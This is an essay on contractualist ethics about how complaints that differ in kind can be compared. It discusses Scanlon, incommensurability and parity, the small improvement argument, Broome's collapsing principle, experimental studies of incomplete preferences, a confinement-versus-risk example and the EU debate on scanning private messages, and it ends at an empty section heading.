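# Comparing Complaints That Differ in Kind: Incommensurability and Parity in Contractualist Ethics

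## How contractualism compares one person's complaint with another's

Contractualism is a moral theory about what people owe to each other. The best-known version is in T. M. Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. In this version, an act is wrong if the person who does it could not justify it to everyone it affects. The main rival theory is utilitarianism. Utilitarians add up gains and losses across people, and consider the right act to be the one that produces the most total well-being. Contractualists instead compare individuals' objections with each other and ask which of them hold.

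Comparing two people's complaints is fairly easy when both stand to lose the same sort of thing, such as hours of pain or years of life. But often one person stands to lose liberty while another faces a risk of death, or one may lose privacy and another safety. Philosophers disagree about what it means to compare such losses, and about what to do when the comparison gives no result.

### The test of reasonable rejection

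In his 1998 book, Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would go against any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*). A principle here is a general rule about which reasons are good enough for acting in a certain way in certain conditions.

Suppose a trumpeter likes to practise at midnight, and the nurse who lives below him works early shifts. One candidate principle permits residents to play loud instruments whenever they like. The nurse's burden under this principle is lost sleep, and her complaint is the objection she makes because of that burden. Another principle forbids loud instruments at night. The trumpeter has a complaint against it because he would have to practise at another time, but his complaint is much weaker than hers. The nurse can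 reasonably reject the permissive principle, but the trumpeter cannot reasonably reject the restrictive one, so practising at midnight is wrong.

Complaints have to rest on personal reasons, which people have because of how living under a principle would affect their own lives. A music lover across town who thinks the world is better with more trumpet playing has no complaint. Odd individual tastes don't decide the matter either. Suikkanen (2005) explains in *Contractualist Replies to the Redundancy Objections* that Scanlon works with "generic" reasons, which draw on common knowledge of what people in a given position have reason to want. Scanlon's examples include bodily injury, being unable to rely on what others promise, and being unable to give special attention to one's projects, friends and family. These already differ in kind, so contractualists face the difficulty of comparing unlike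 burdens from the start.

Now suppose that the trumpeter has thirty friends who would each mildly enjoy a midnight concert. On the 1998 view, their enjoyment cannot be added together to outweigh the nurse's complaint. We compare her complaint with each friend's separately, which is called pairwise comparison, and hers is stronger every time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the rule, if a principle burdens me, but every alternative puts a greater burden on someone else, my burden gives me no reason to reject the principle.

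In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, a draft he presented at a New York University colloquium in October 2025, Scanlon gives up this "strictly bilateral" reading and offers a new account of how numbers count. The new account still depends on knowing when one person's reason is equivalent to another's, so comparing single complaints remains the basic step.

Scanlon denies that "reasonably" is a moral term, although it can look like one introduced too early. On his account, it is reasonable to do what one has sufficient reason to do, given a specified range of considerations, just as it is reasonable to believe what the available evidence supports. When a person is deciding whether to reject a principle, those considerations are their own personal reasons and the opposing personal reasons of others. The trumpeter cannot settle the matter by claiming a right to play, because contractualists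 want to explain what rights people have and why anyone should respect them.

### Security, and principles that leave gaps on purpose

One reason to compare principles rather than the effects of a single act is that small effects add up within a life. After one midnight rehearsal the nurse has a bad morning, but if there is a rehearsal every night she may lose her job. Scanlon gives another reason, based on what John Stuart Mill called "security". People have reason to want certain things not to happen to them, and a further reason to want to be able to count on their not happening. A nurse who knows that her neighbours accept a rule about quiet nights can go to bed without listening for the trumpet. If the trumpeter were free to play at night, she would lose that assurance even if he never played.

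Reasons of security appear on both sides of many disputes, because people want both to be safe from demands and intrusions and to be able to rely on help when they need it. Unlike years of life, this kind of assurance does not come in amounts. Scanlon concedes that including it complicates judgments about reasons and makes the theory less clear, and perhaps less explanatory.

Scanlon's main example is the duty to keep promises. If you have assured someone that you will do something, and you have good reason to think that they want the assurance and may rely on it, this is normally a conclusive reason to do it. The word "normally" allows for exceptions, because a third person in desperate need of help could reasonably reject a principle that had none. A principle that released people from a promise whenever breaking it would do a third party more good would also fail, since promises would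 then assure nobody of anything. The acceptable principle lies somewhere between these, and Scanlon does not think anyone can say in the abstract how serious the need must be to justify breaking a promise.

He calls such principles "schematic". They identify the parties, how a certain kind of conduct affects them, and the kind of reason that could justify an exception, but we must judge whether a reason of that kind is sufficient in a given case. In doing so, we have to consider the benefit of helping, the benefit of keeping this particular promise, and how far an exception for cases of this sort would weaken everybody's ability to give and rely on assurances.

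W. D. Ross, the twentieth-century British philosopher whose view Scanlon calls intuitionism, would describe the same case as a conflict between a duty to keep promises and a duty to help people. Each is a "prima facie" duty, which binds unless something morally weightier outweighs it, and the agent has to judge which is more pressing. Scanlon thinks it more informative to ask whether people would have sufficient reason to reject a principle containing a particular exception. To answer, the agent considers who would live under the exception, what they could no longer count on, and who would go without help if there were no exception. The agent still has to make a judgment at the end. Scanlon says the answer may be unclear for a promise made to a dying person, and that this is why the question seems difficult.

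Critics have challenged that final judgment. Suikkanen explains their charge using Scanlon's Rescue Principle, which requires people to relieve someone's "dire plight" when they can do so with a slight or moderate sacrifice. The critics suspect that people decide what counts as dire or moderate by consulting their existing moral opinions about how much help they owe, in which case the test of reasonable rejection adds little. Suikkanen accepts that no single criterion determines the strength of objections, but replies that the contractualist procedure can still supply standards for judging them.

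The charge is strongest where the complaints differ in kind. Anyone can check a judgment between five hours of pain and five minutes of the same pain by comparing the quantities. No such check is available when weighing sleep against music, or a promise against a stranger's need, and a person's prior moral view could easily decide the comparison unnoticed.

### Why sufficiency and not weight

For Scanlon, talk of a reason's weight is shorthand for claims about which facts are sufficient reasons for doing what, in which circumstances. The fact that a stove is hot is a reason not to touch it, and there is no separate quantity of reason to weigh. He therefore rejects the common way of talking about reasons as if they were objects on a scale, with the heavier side winning. If that picture were right, two burdens of different kinds would have to be put into the same units before anyone could compare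 them.

He had worked this out earlier in a general account of practical reasons, which Sampson (2015), in *Against Scanlon's Theory of the Strength of Practical Reasons*, states exactly. Write R(p, x, c, a) for "fact p is a reason for person x, in circumstances c, to do a", and SR(p, x, c, a) for "p is a sufficient reason" for the same. Then a fact q outweighs a fact p when all of the following hold:

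- R(p, x, c, a) and R(q, x, c, b), where x cannot do both a and b;
- SR(q, x, c, b), but not SR(p, x, c, a);
- SR(p, x, c′, a), where c′ is as similar as possible to c in the reasons present, except that q does not hold.

In the trumpeter's case, p is the fact that midnight is his only free hour, and a is rejecting the rule about quiet nights. The fact that the nurse would lose her sleep is q, and b is accepting the rule. Because the nurse lives below, q is a sufficient reason for b, and p is not a sufficient reason for a. If the flat below were empty, p would be sufficient. So q outweighs p, and reaching this conclusion doesn't require expressing the value of sleep in terms of music.

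Even when a loss can be measured in units, the measurement can inform a judgment about whether a reason is sufficient but can't replace it. Five years of life are more than five days, but how strong a reason they give may also depend on how badly off the person would be without them. Scanlon is inclined to agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit on this point.

Sampson objects that some reasons clearly differ in strength although they can never oppose each other. A person has stronger reason to get to hospital after losing both legs to a land mine than after breaking a leg, and no one can be in both situations at once. Comparing the reasons by asking in which of two separate but similar situations the reason is sufficient leads to a contradiction. If the injured person's mother urgently needs help, losing both legs may be a sufficient reason to go to hospital when breaking a leg is not. If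 a mob on every road is killing anyone without two legs, the answer is reversed, so each reason comes out stronger than the other.

This is a serious problem for a theory of all reasons. It is less serious for the contractualist test, because the two complaints concern the same principle and so arise in the same situation. Sampson's example still gives us reason not to assume that a complaint that defeats another under one principle would also defeat it under a different principle, where other reasons apply.

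### A partial ordering, and questions without answers

Utilitarians who want to maximise total happiness need to know how much each person gains or loses, in units that are the same for everyone. According to Scanlon, contractualists need only a partial ordering of reasons, by which he means a set of yes-or-no answers about whether a reason R is sufficient for rejecting a principle, given the opposing reasons O1, O2, …, On.

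A partial ordering is a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. For example, if flats are ranked by price and size together, a flat that is both cheaper and larger than another ranks above it, but a flat that is cheaper and smaller ranks neither above nor below. Scanlon's test does not require a complete ordering, in which at least one of any two items ranks at least as high as the other.

When the ordering does not rank two opposed complaints, and each of the two available acts burdens one of the two people, the verdict depends on whether each complaint is sufficient for rejecting the principle that permits the act burdening that person. If only one complaint is sufficient, the act that burdens that person is wrong and the other is permissible. If neither is sufficient, either act is permissible. If both are sufficient, each act is wrong, so the agent cannot avoid acting wrongly. Scanlon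 does not exclude that sort of outcome in advance. He mentions, as a darker possibility, that morality's aspiration to be justifiable to everyone might be impossible to fulfil.

There may also be no answer. Scanlon does not hold that every question about the sufficiency of reasons has a true answer, even though the central claim of his *Being Realistic About Reasons* (2014) is that there are irreducibly normative truths about reasons. In the 2025 draft, he argues that facts about what we owe to each other are facts about the sufficiency of reasons, and that facts about reasons are not, as far as we can tell, fully determinate. If some claims about reasons are neither true nor false, some claims about right and wrong may also be neither.

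The argument is conditional and includes no method for recognising the cases to which it applies. Scanlon returns to hard cases in the draft's closing pages and uses the word "unclear", which could mean that there is no answer or only that the answer is difficult to see. He admits there that judgments of sufficiency may seem much less clear than the moral conclusions they are supposed to explain. He replies that contractualism at least forces people to state the reasons behind their moral views and defend the importance they give them, and he asks what other account would do better. That is a fair challenge to his rivals, but it leaves open what an agent should do when the reasons have been stated and the comparison still gives no result.

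### No common unit, no ranking, no knowledge

A comparison can fail in several ways that are easily confused. The mildest is the lack of a common unit, which is what "incommensurable" means here. Incommensurable burdens may still be easy to rank. For example, sleep and trumpet practice have no common unit, but the nurse's complaint is plainly stronger. Usage varies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reserves the word for pairs in which neither item is better and the two are not equally good.

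Failing to rank two complaints is a more serious problem. In a hard comparison, neither complaint seems stronger, but they don't seem equal either. They may be incomparable, meaning that no relation of strength holds between them. Or, if the philosopher Ruth Chang is right, they may be on a par, meaning that they are comparable even though neither is stronger and they are not equal.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a comparison usually relates two things in a particular respect. Contractualism compares complaints in respect of their strength as grounds for rejecting a principle. So someone who sees no way to say whether liberty is more valuable than safety in general may still be able to say whose complaint against a particular rule is stronger.

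Finally, two complaints may have a ranking that nobody knows. If no one has checked how much sound comes through the trumpeter's floor, someone can go and listen. Some philosophers think most apparent failures of ranking are of this kind, and that better knowledge would reveal the ranking.

When two complaints differ in kind and neither has proved stronger after full investigation, the result can be read in three ways. It may be a tie, meaning that the complaints are exactly equal in strength, so it is fair to toss a coin, and any small addition to one side should decide the matter. It may be a gap, meaning that there is no fact about which complaint is stronger, so further inquiry would be pointless, and anyone who announced a winner would be claiming to have found something that does not exist. Or it may be a call for judgment, meaning that no measurement settles the comparison, and someone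 has to judge which reason suffices, or commit to one side, and answer for having done so. The small-improvement test, which slightly strengthens one complaint, can show that two complaints were not tied, but it does not distinguish a gap from a call for judgment.

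## A confinement order: lost liberty against the risk of death

Suppose a postman may be carrying a dangerous infection, and a health authority is considering a rule that would confine people in his position to their homes for 30 days. If he goes on delivering letters, a shopkeeper on his round faces a 1-in-2,000 risk of dying. The authority will pay him in full while he stays at home, he is in no danger, and nobody else has anything at stake. The numbers are invented.

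The rule would confine him to his house for a month, and without it she would face the risk of death. Contractualists disagree about how far a low probability weakens a complaint about a possible death, so anyone who compares the two complaints has to take a view on that. Her complaint would plainly be stronger if the confinement lasted one day, and let us assume his would be stronger if it lasted a year. Suppose that at 30 days neither complaint seems stronger, even after we think it over carefully.

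### Taking one day away

We can use the small-improvement test to see what follows if the two complaints are equally strong. Let L30 be the postman's complaint against 30 days at home, L29 his complaint against 29 days, and R the shopkeeper's complaint against the risk of death.

1. Suppose L30 and R are exactly equal in strength.
2. L29 is weaker than L30, because the postman would lose a day less.
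3. A complaint that is weaker than one of two equal complaints is also weaker than the other.
4. So L29 is weaker than R, and the authority can impose 29 days without further thought.
5. But L29 does not seem weaker than R. Anyone who could not decide about 30 days is still unable to decide about 29.
6. So L30 and R were not equal.

When the burdens are of the same kind, a difference of one day does decide whose complaint is stronger. Suppose two postmen each face 30 days at home and the authority needs to confine only one of them. If one man's term is cut to 29 days, his complaint becomes the weaker, and the authority should confine him.

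Lengthening the confinement gives the same result. Each extra day strengthens the postman's complaint and leaves the shopkeeper's unchanged, so the two can be equal at one length at most. If we hesitate at every length from 20 days to 45, equality can explain our hesitation at only one of those 26 lengths.

In the best-known version of the argument, from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagines a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still does not seem better than the musical one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage had hinted at a similar argument about preferences in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published one in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974, and Derek Parfit and Walter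 Sinnott-Armstrong gave their own versions in the 1980s. Ruth Chang later named it the Small Improvement Argument.

### Where the argument could fail

Step 2 looks safe, provided nothing else changes with the length. If the postman's daughter is getting married on the thirtieth day, cutting that day removes much more than a thirtieth of his burden. Someone could also say that complaints rest on generic reasons, and that "about a month at home" covers both 29 and 30 days. In that case L29 and L30 are the same complaint, and the test needs a bigger step. It can start again at 25 days if the comparison still seems unsettled there.

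Step 3 is hard to give up, because it is part of what "equal in strength" means. A principle that looks similar is that if L29 is weaker than L30, and L30 is not stronger than R, then L29 is weaker than R. This holds for complete orderings but fails for partial ones, such as the ranking of flats by price and size. If the landlord of a large, expensive flat takes one euro off the rent, the flat is better than it was, but it still ranks neither above nor below a small, cheap one. Someone who believes that complaints are only partially ordered will reject this principle but can keep step 3.

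That leaves step 5, which is based on how things seem to us. We can't see that L29 is weaker than R, so we conclude that it is not weaker. Under two rival explanations of hard comparisons, we are right that we can't see this but wrong to draw that conclusion.

### Perhaps nobody knows which complaint is stronger

One explanation is that the complaints have an exact ranking that we don't know. A rough calculation shows how this could be so. Suppose the shopkeeper can expect forty more years of life, or 14,600 days. A 1-in-2,000 risk of losing them amounts to an average loss of 7.3 days. The postman's 30 days of confinement keep some of their value, since he can still read, cook and telephone his friends. Let *f* be the share of a day's value that confinement takes away. If strength depended only on these amounts, the complaints would be equal when 30 × *f* = 7.3, which makes *f* about 0.243.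 For 29 days, the matching value is about 0.252.

We would need to know *f* to within a hundredth to notice that cutting one day had settled the comparison. Suppose an official is sure only that *f* lies between 0.15 and 0.35, and thinks every value in that range equally likely. She should put the chance that the shopkeeper's complaint is stronger at 47 per cent for 30 days and 51 per cent for 29. She will feel just as puzzled after the cut as before it, even though one complaint may have been stronger all along.

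Contractualists need not accept this way of converting risk into days, and Scanlon would not expect amounts alone to determine how strong a reason is. The calculation still shows that our hesitation at 29 days proves little, since we would expect the same from someone badly informed about an exact ranking. Ignorance explains the hesitation just as well if the unknown fact is whether a reason is sufficient, rather than a number of days.

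It is hard to say what the unknown fact would be. We already know the length of the confinement and the size of the risk, and we could add everything about the postman's habits and the shopkeeper's health. A defender of the ignorance reading would still have to hold that some further truth makes *f* 0.26 and not 0.23. Some philosophers, among them Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen, accept truths of this sort for vague words in general. On their view, epistemicism, an exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, though nobody can find out what it is. Someone who believes this about "bald" has little reason to deny it about "stronger complaint". For everyone else, having to accept such truths is a serious objection to a complete ranking.

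### Perhaps "stronger than" is vague

On most accounts of vagueness, vague words have no hidden borders. Some men are bald, some are not, and for some it is neither true nor false that they are bald, however carefully we count their hairs. "Stronger than" may have borderline cases too. People who use "stronger" correctly could reasonably set *f* at 0.2 or 0.3, and its meaning rules out neither. At 0.2 the shopkeeper's complaint is stronger than the postman's against 30 days, and at 0.3 it is weaker. It is therefore neither true nor false that hers is stronger.

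On this reading, step 5 isn't true. "L29 is weaker than R" is indeterminate, and we have mistaken it for false. Espinoza makes this objection in *The small improvement argument*, arguing that we cannot use the argument to distinguish incomparability from the indeterminacy that arises when words such as "better than" are vague. The complaints may still stand in one of the three familiar relations. On any precise meaning of "stronger", one complaint is stronger or the two are equal, but which of these holds depends on the meaning we choose.

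If this is right, the hard comparison is less mysterious, because we already need vagueness to make sense of words like "bald" and "tall". But vagueness helps the authority no more than a gap would, since it may be neither true nor false that confining the postman is wrong.

### Broome's collapsing argument

So far vagueness is only a possible explanation of hard comparisons. The philosopher John Broome argued for something stronger in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997). He claimed that if a comparative such as "stronger than" is vague at all, then there can be no cases in which it is simply false that either item is stronger and false that they are equal. His argument depends on what he called the collapsing principle. Applied to complaints, it runs:

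*If it is false that B's complaint is stronger than A's, and it is not false that A's is stronger than B's, then it is true that A's is stronger than B's.*

The reason to believe this is that A's complaint seems clearly ahead of B's. It is a mistake to say that B's complaint is stronger, but not a mistake to say that A's is. If we had to give a prize to the stronger complaint, A's would be the obvious choice.

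The possible rules range from one day at home to 365, and each can be compared with the same 1-in-2,000 risk. Suppose there is a gap at 30 days, so that it is false that the postman's complaint is stronger and false that the shopkeeper's is. At 365 days, it is true that the confined man's complaint is stronger, so this claim must change from false to true somewhere between 30 and 365 days. If "stronger" is vague, the change is not abrupt, and at some lengths the claim is neither true nor false. Suppose 50 days is one of them.

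The postman's complaint is stronger at 50 days than at 30. It was already false at 30 days that the shopkeeper's complaint was stronger, so it must be false at 50 days too. At 50 days, then, it is false that hers is stronger and not false that his is. By the collapsing principle, it is true that his is stronger. This is a contradiction, because we chose 50 days as a length at which it is neither true nor false that his is stronger.

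Someone who believes in the gap could escape the argument by giving the gap a sharp border. For example, it might be false at 51 days that the postman's complaint is stronger, and true at 52. Broome thought this incredible for a word like "stronger", and concluded that there is no gap. On his view, "his is stronger" and "hers is stronger" are both neither true nor false at the lengths in the middle. The collapsing principle doesn't apply there, because it applies only when one of the statements is false.

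This argument works only if the collapsing principle is true, and several philosophers have offered counterexamples. One kind assumes that a complaint is stronger only if it ranks higher on every reasonable way of comparing liberty with risk. Some ways are clearly reasonable, and others are borderline. At 50 days, the postman's complaint might rank higher on all the clearly reasonable ways but lower on one borderline way. It is then false that the shopkeeper's complaint is stronger, because it ranks lower on the clearly reasonable ways. It is neither true nor false that the postman's is stronger, because that depends on whether the borderline way is reasonable. The principle implies that the postman's complaint is stronger, and therefore that the borderline way is unreasonable, although nothing about that way of comparing has changed. In 2009 Wlodek Rabinowicz used a formal model with many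 permissible rankings to argue that vagueness and incommensurability can coexist.

Luke Elson objects more generally that the principle leads to a contradiction wherever there are borderline cases. Suppose one man ranks above another only when the first is bald and the second is not, and compare a borderline bald man with a man who has a full head of hair. It is false that the hairy man ranks above the borderline man, and not false that the borderline man ranks above the hairy one. By the principle, the borderline man ranks higher, so he is bald, which contradicts his being borderline. Johan Gustafsson denies that the collapsing principle rules out borderline cases, but he too finds it implausible. Cristian Constantinescu has defended the principle, and Henrik Andersson and Anders Herlitz have defended a version of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the counterexamples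 weaken Broome's case.

Someone can hold that hard comparisons are cases of vagueness without accepting the principle. Elson rejects it and has still argued that we don't need anything more exotic than vagueness to explain them. But without the principle, there is no proof that vagueness rules out gaps, so the postman's case could be either vagueness or a gap.

### What people say when asked

Step 5 relies on a claim about how people respond to small changes, which Messerli and Reuter (2016) tested in *Hard cases of comparison*. They recruited paid participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and asked 99 of them to compare a successful career as a lawyer with one as an artist, and 97 others to compare careers at two similar law firms. Then they added two days of holiday to one option in each pair. Among those who had called the law firms neither better nor worse, 85 per cent now preferred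 the firm with the extra holiday. Of the 42 who had said the same about the lawyer and the artist, only 9 now preferred the lawyer's career, and 33 still said neither was better.

The experimenters ran the same test on less important choices. When they added a dollar to one option, 77 per cent of those who had been undecided between two fitness clubs favoured the improved club, but 60 per cent of those undecided between sport and an evening with friends stayed undecided. Messerli and Reuter take this second study as evidence against the ignorance reading, because most people know what sport and evenings with friends are like, and fine-grained uncertainty about one's preferences should disappear once one option improves. The reply works if people are nearly sure of their preferences, but not if they are very unsure, since a dollar would then change their confidence as little as one day changed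 the official's.

The experimenters also asked whether being a lawyer with two extra days of holiday was better than being one without them. This corresponds to step 2, which philosophers had treated as obvious. Of the 33 people who had stayed undecided, 20 said yes. The paper describes these 20 as violating transitivity, but they violate the principle that fails for flats, so their answers are consistent if their preferences form only a partial ordering. They are also only 20 of the 99 people who began with the lawyer and the artist.

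In a follow-up study, *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, Reuter and Messerli (2017) let people supply their own hard cases. They asked 151 participants to name two drinks, two events or two courses of study that they could not rank, and then took 5 per cent off the price of one. They asked another 161 to name two countries and imagine living in one of them for either a year or 25 years. Here the improvement was an extra dollar a week in one country. The table shows how many stayed undecided after the improvement, and how many of those rated the improved option above the original version of it.

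| Choice | Study | Still undecided | Rated the improved option above the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer or artist | Messerli and Reuter | 33 | 20 |
| Sport or friends | Messerli and Reuter | 24 | 17 |
| Two drinks | Reuter and Messerli | 21 | 6 |
| Two events | Reuter and Messerli | 14 | 3 |
| Two courses of study | Reuter and Messerli | 29 | 17 |
| Two countries, one year | Reuter and Messerli | 39 | 13 |
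| Two countries, 25 years | Reuter and Messerli | 42 | 22 |

Across all the rows, about half of the people who gave the answers philosophers expect in the first part of the test (98 of 202) did not give the expected answer at the end. But when Reuter and Messerli put only the last question to 103 new participants, between 85 and 91 per cent preferred the discounted option, so the first result does not show that a discount makes a drink no better. Reuter and Messerli suggest that people who have just dismissed a discount as too small to matter go on ignoring it because they are sorting options into coarse classes. Someone who has just said that one day makes no difference between the postman and the shopkeeper might likewise say that 29 days at home is no better than 30.

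The same paper reports a test of the common claim that tossing a coin is fine between equal options but inappropriate in a hard case. Among participants for whom the choice was hard, 11 of 21 accepted a coin toss for drinks, 11 of 14 for events and 15 of 29 for courses. The figures were similar for people who seemed to regard their options as equal, though the groups are too small to rule out a moderate difference. The importance of the choice had a clearer effect. 62 of 83 people would toss a coin over where to spend a year, but only 39 of 78 over where to spend 25 years.

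All these people were choosing for themselves, between imaginary options. A person who is happy to choose her own degree by tossing a coin might not agree that an authority may decide someone else's liberty the same way.

### Gambles, with and without "I don't know"

Economists have used real money to study the same question of whether people's preferences are complete or leave some pairs of options unranked. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) reports an experiment in which 639 participants compared pairs of gambles that paid different amounts depending on whether a dictionary's word of the day was a verb. Participants could say that they preferred one gamble, ranked the two exactly the same, or didn't know how they ranked them. To encourage honest answers, the experimenters estimated each person's preferences from the rankings and could pay a bonus based on what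 the estimate predicted the person would choose in a new comparison. They left "don't know" answers out of the estimate.

In this experiment 39 per cent of participants answered "don't know" at least once, but the answer was given in only 2 to 3 per cent of all comparisons. Those who used it did so an average of 3.3 times in 50 questions. They tended to use it for gambles that were far apart, and to report indifference for gambles that were close together. When participants compared a gamble with itself, 93 per cent ranked the two the same and under 1 per cent said they didn't know. Participants evidently did not use "don't know" to mean that two gambles were tied.

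The study also bears on whether hard comparisons come from missing facts. The experimenters told separate groups the odds, so nobody in them had to guess how often the word was a verb. In these groups, 37 per cent answered "don't know" at least once, almost the same proportion as before. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that the difficulty comes mostly from people's tastes, here their attitudes to risk, and not from their beliefs about the odds. We should likewise not expect better epidemiology to tell us how to compare the postman's month with a risk whose size we already know. The result does not refute the ignorance reading, since people could have exact tastes that they cannot discover.

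Other experiments look for incomplete preferences in people's choices. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), about half the participants made choices that don't fit complete preferences combined with Certainty Independence, a standard assumption that mixing each of two options with the same sure outcome doesn't change which one a person prefers. Such choices might mean that preferences are complete but the assumption is wrong, so the experimenters designed a second task to separate the two explanations. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, used a different method and found choices that even flexible models of complete preferences often could not explain. They attribute deliberate randomising to indifference and hedging as well as to incomplete preferences, so a person who tosses a coin may still have complete preferences.

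These were all choices between uncertain prospects, mostly for money. The postman's and the shopkeeper's burdens have much less in common than two gambles do. Nielsen and Rigotti found that people chose "don't know" much more often when some payoffs were hidden or written as awkward formulas. Of 200 new participants, 76 per cent chose it at least once. This makes it plausible that unlike burdens are even harder to rank, but complicated arithmetic and a conflict between liberty and safety may be difficult for different reasons.

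### Exchange rates from the pandemic

A practical objection to this doubt is that governments weighed restrictions against deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, and researchers asked the public how to do it. If people can say how much of one burden they would accept to avoid a certain amount of the other, the complaints seem to have a common measure.

The clearest example is a Dutch survey by Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter, reported in *Diabolical dilemmas of COVID-19* (2020). They questioned 1,009 adults on 22 April 2020, the day after the prime minister announced that most of the lockdown would stay in place. Each respondent chose nine times between two ways of ending the lockdown, described by seven effects: deaths, lasting physical injuries, lasting mental injuries, children falling behind at school, households losing income, a one-off tax, and pressure on health workers. For example, a respondent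 might have to choose between more deaths with a lower tax and fewer deaths with a higher one.

The researchers then looked for the set of weights that best fitted the answers. In their basic model, each strategy's score *V* is the sum of its effects, each multiplied by its weight. The probability of choosing the first strategy is e^V₁ / (e^V₁ + e^V₂), so people usually choose the strategy with the higher score, and choose nearly at random when the scores are close. Dividing one weight by another gives an exchange rate between the two effects. The weight for deaths was −0.572 per 10,000, and the weight for physical injuries was −0.588 per 100,000, so one death counted about as much as ten lasting physical injuries. By the same method, avoiding one death counted as much as avoiding 15 lasting mental injuries, a lasting educational disadvantage for 18 children, or a long-term loss of income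 for 77 households.

Chorus and colleagues offer some support for these rates. Their survey implied a value of about 2.3 million euros in extra tax for each death avoided, close to the 2.61 million that the Dutch road authority was using. But the survey's averages hide large disagreements. When the researchers divided respondents into three groups by the weights they applied, they found no significant weight on deaths in the first group, about a fifth of the sample, so a rate "per death avoided" means very little for those people.

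None of the seven effects was confinement, so the survey does not measure how many days at home people would accept for each death avoided. A Portuguese survey with 2,191 responses, *Trade-offs during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), came closer by including restrictions on daily life among the effects to be traded against deaths. It also calculated rates of substitution from respondents' choices.

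But a calculation of this kind will produce a rate whether or not the respondents have one. Imagine a respondent who thinks the shopkeeper's complaint is stronger when the confinement is shorter than 20 days, and the postman's when it is longer than 45, but who cannot rank them in between. A survey asks her about lengths spread evenly from 5 to 60 days, and she must answer "confine" or "leave free" each time. She always chooses "confine" below 20 days and "leave free" above 45, and she picks at random in between. A curve fitted to her answers will cross the halfway mark at about 32.5 days. The analyst will report that a 1-in-2,000 risk of death is worth 32.5 days at home, although the respondent has no such rate. A second respondent who did have that rate, but often made mistakes near it, could give much the same answers. A language model that had to choose one of the two options every time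 would also appear to have a rate.

The Dutch researchers chose their method partly because people find it very hard to say directly how many lasting mental injuries they would tolerate to avoid one death. They assume that the weights exist and that people struggle to state them. But people might also struggle because, over some range, no weight exists. In a small example of the same problem, Messerli and Reuter asked 71 people who were undecided between law and architecture how many extra days of holiday would make them choose one of the two. The average answer was 9.14 days, but the scale ran from 0 to 21 and did not let people answer that no number would persuade them.

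In Nielsen and Rigotti's study, people made far more inconsistent choices when they could not answer "indifferent" or "don't know", and those two answers explained about a third of the inconsistencies. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) also compared forced and unforced choice, and found that a model of incomplete preferences fitted most people who sometimes put off choosing better than a model of ordinary rational choice did. However, Nielsen and Rigotti found that people who stated a clear preference made the same choice 86 per cent of the time when forced to choose, and they think forced choices approximate people's tastes fairly well in simple settings. A lockdown survey may be similarly reliable at the extremes, where nearly everyone would confine the postman for a day and almost no one would for a year. It is least informative at around 30 days, where he and the shopkeeper need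 an answer.

Even an accurate rate wouldn't answer the contractualist's question. The Dutch respondents compared totals, such as thousands of deaths and hundreds of thousands of injuries, and the model averaged their views. The result can help a government predict how much support a policy will have. But the postman is asking whether his month at home gives him sufficient reason to reject the rule when one other person faces this risk, and the authority can't answer him by reporting how many strangers would have chosen the rule.

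## Scanning private messages: privacy against physical safety

The postman's confinement could grow one day at a time, and anyone could tell which of two confinements was worse. Losses of privacy also run from slight to severe. At one end, software compares a single photograph with a list, and at the other, strangers read everything a person writes. Ruth Chang has used series like this to argue that two things can be on a par and therefore comparable. The European Union is negotiating a law on child sexual abuse material in private messages, and much of the dispute is about how severe a loss of privacy companies may cause.

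### The law and the people it affects

The European Commission proposed the law in May 2022. According to the Council of the EU's *Rules to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2026), the proposal would require online services to detect, report and remove abuse material, and to detect grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Critics call the proposal "Chat Control". The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have been negotiating the text with the Commission since December 2025. The Council's version leaves out compulsory detection orders, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*.

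Meanwhile, companies that scan messages voluntarily need a temporary exemption from the EU law that protects the confidentiality of messages. The previous exemption expired on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament had voted 311 to 228 against extending it. The Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted the current one, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), in July, and it applies until 3 April 2028. It does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read, or audio. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently scan voluntarily, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

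The negotiators have not agreed on what should replace these rules. Rudl (2026) reported in November, in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, that the Parliament's team insists that companies search only particular users' messages, only with a judge's permission, and only for known material. At least nine governments want companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest based partly on a leaked German diplomatic cable. The governments' representatives met on 2 December, and the negotiators planned to finish on 8 December.

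Encryption is also in dispute. In June, the Council of the EU recorded a provisional agreement that the permanent law would not oblige anyone to decrypt messages. In December, the German bar association warned that under a new proposal, the rules on voluntary scanning would no longer explicitly protect encrypted messages. Companies might then check messages on a user's device before encrypting them.

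A child whose abuse would go undetected has the most obvious complaint against a ban on scanning. In the interim regulation, the European Parliament and Council write that voluntary scanning helps to identify and rescue victims, and that people suffer again when images of their abuse circulate for years. They also accept that scanning interferes with the privacy of every user, suspected or not. If the software wrongly flags a user, they may lose their account or come to the attention of the police. Children can object to scanning too, because a victim may need a confidential way to reach a trusted adult or a lawyer.

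The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* gives a figure of more than 20.5 million reports of suspected abuse material in 2024, and the services that scan messages have very many users. Neither total counts directly in a pairwise comparison. The number of victims matters only as evidence of the risk that one child faces, and a user's complaint is no stronger because everyone else shares it.

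### What a user loses when nobody reads her messages

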